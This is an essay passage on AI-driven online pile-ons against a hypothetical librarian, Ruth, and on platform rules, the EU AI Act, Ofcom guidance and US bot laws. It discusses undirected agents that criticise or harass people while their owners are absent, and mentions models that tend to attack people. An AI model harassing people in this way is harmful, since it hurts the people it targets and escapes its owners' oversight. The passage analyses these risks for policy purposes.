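Even a reply defending the target can prolong attention to a post. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which both supportive and opposing comments increased the time people spent viewing a post by up to 43%. If a platform's algorithm treats that time as a sign of interest, a defender's reply could help the post spread.

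*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that contact with AI made people less hostile towards political opponents. An assistant that talks privately with its user before he posts could have a similar effect without adding to the notifications of the person being attacked. Twitter reduced offensive posting by asking people to reconsider offensive tweets before they posted them.

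AI characters can also help people practise defending someone. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Attention*, observed 34 young adults on a simulated platform where language models played bullies, victims and bystanders. Some participants scrolled past the bullying, and others confused the bully with the victim for up to half an hour. Those who intervened usually began with private messages. They saw a reason to comment publicly once they realised that doing so shows the audience what is acceptable. Because the bullying was simulated, the study can't show whether they would do the same for Ruth.

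### Who answers for an undirected agent

An agent can criticise someone while its owner is asleep. X's *Automation rules* (2026) still make the account holder "ultimately responsible" for what the account does, including through other companies' software. This gives owners a reason to supervise their agents, but it works only if somebody can identify the owner, and the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun, for example, is still anonymous.

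The rule also works better for one agent than for a thousand. If a thousand owners' agents each send Ruth one polite reproach, each owner is responsible for a message that would be acceptable by itself. Harassment law in England and Wales generally requires a course of conduct, meaning at least two occasions when there is a single victim. An owner whose agent wrote to Ruth once would probably not meet that condition, however many other agents also wrote to her.

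Only the platform can see the total number of messages sent to one person as it grows, so it is best placed to slow them down. The company that supplies the model might notice thousands of requests containing the same screenshot, but only by monitoring what its customers' agents read. It would be reasonable to hold owners responsible for what their agents post and platforms for the volume they deliver to one person. Developers should also bear some responsibility if they release a model they know tends to attack people.

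### The rules at the end of 2026

X's rules, last updated in April 2026, already forbid much of what an undirected agent might do to Ruth. Anyone who runs an AI reply bot needs prior written approval from X. The bot may reply only to people who have invited contact, and only once per interaction. X also prohibits using automation to like posts, post about trending topics or harass people. X's *Developer Guidelines* require automated accounts to carry a label, name their operator and link to an account that a person manages. An agent told to "Join discussions that parents would care about" would break these rules as soon as it replied to a stranger, so the main uncertainty is how well X enforces them.

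In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers whose AI systems interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The duty to disclose published text doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, who probably include many agent owners. An agent could also disclose that it is an AI and still condemn someone.

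The United Kingdom has the most specific guidance on pile-ons, but much of it is voluntary. Ofcom's *A safer life online for women and girls* explains that the Online Safety Act requires companies to assess the risk of illegal harms such as harassment. Ofcom's November 2025 recommendations on volume limits and blocking many accounts go beyond the Act's requirements, and The Independent notes that they are not enforceable. Ofcom will report on companies' progress in summer 2027 and may then ask the government for stronger legislation.

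Some duties are becoming stricter. Mobile News' *Dating and social apps face tough new Ofcom safety rules* reported in June 2026 that users must be able to disable comments. Ofcom's latest draft amendments to its codes on illegal content and the protection of children went to the Secretary of State on 16 November, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026).

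American states mostly regulate bots that sell things or influence elections. California's bot-disclosure law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Utah and Maine have disclosure laws for AI in consumer dealings. An agent that pretends to be a parent and criticises a librarian would normally break none of these laws, because it isn't doing business with anyone or trying to influence a vote.

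### Protecting fair criticism

Outrage can be useful when it presses someone to correct a false claim or draws attention to wrongdoing that an institution would prefer to ignore. Stray and colleagues describe conflict as a basic feature of democracy and aim to make it constructive, not to eliminate it. A ranking system that lowers every outraged post would protect a company that had poisoned a river as well as a librarian criticized for throwing away mouldy books.

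Suppressing criticism can also fail to calm it. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) simulated the public reaction to an incident on the Xi'an metro in China. The official response emphasised a passenger's disruptive behaviour, while the public mostly criticised how a security guard had treated the passenger. When the simulation included that response and limits on the discussion's reach, negative attitudes among the simulated users persisted and grew, as they had in reality. When it included neither, attitudes stayed comparatively stable. The result is only suggestive because the users were artificial, but it suggests that platforms should not rely on the authorities' view of what is inflammatory when deciding what to restrict.

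The case also shows how hard it is to protect only private individuals. The guard represented an institution and the public had reason to examine his conduct, but he was also one person who could have faced thousands of strangers. A limit on automated replies would protect both him and a government minister. It would do little harm to public debate, because human critics could still write.

Measures that change how people treat one another are harder to justify, although based on the branching model they could have the largest effect. Slower sharing and lower ranking reduce fair criticism as well as unfair criticism. Showing the target's reply beside the accusation is less risky because it adds information and leaves the criticism in place. Ruth's explanation would probably satisfy many of her critics, but a company without a good answer would gain little from having its reply shown this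 way.
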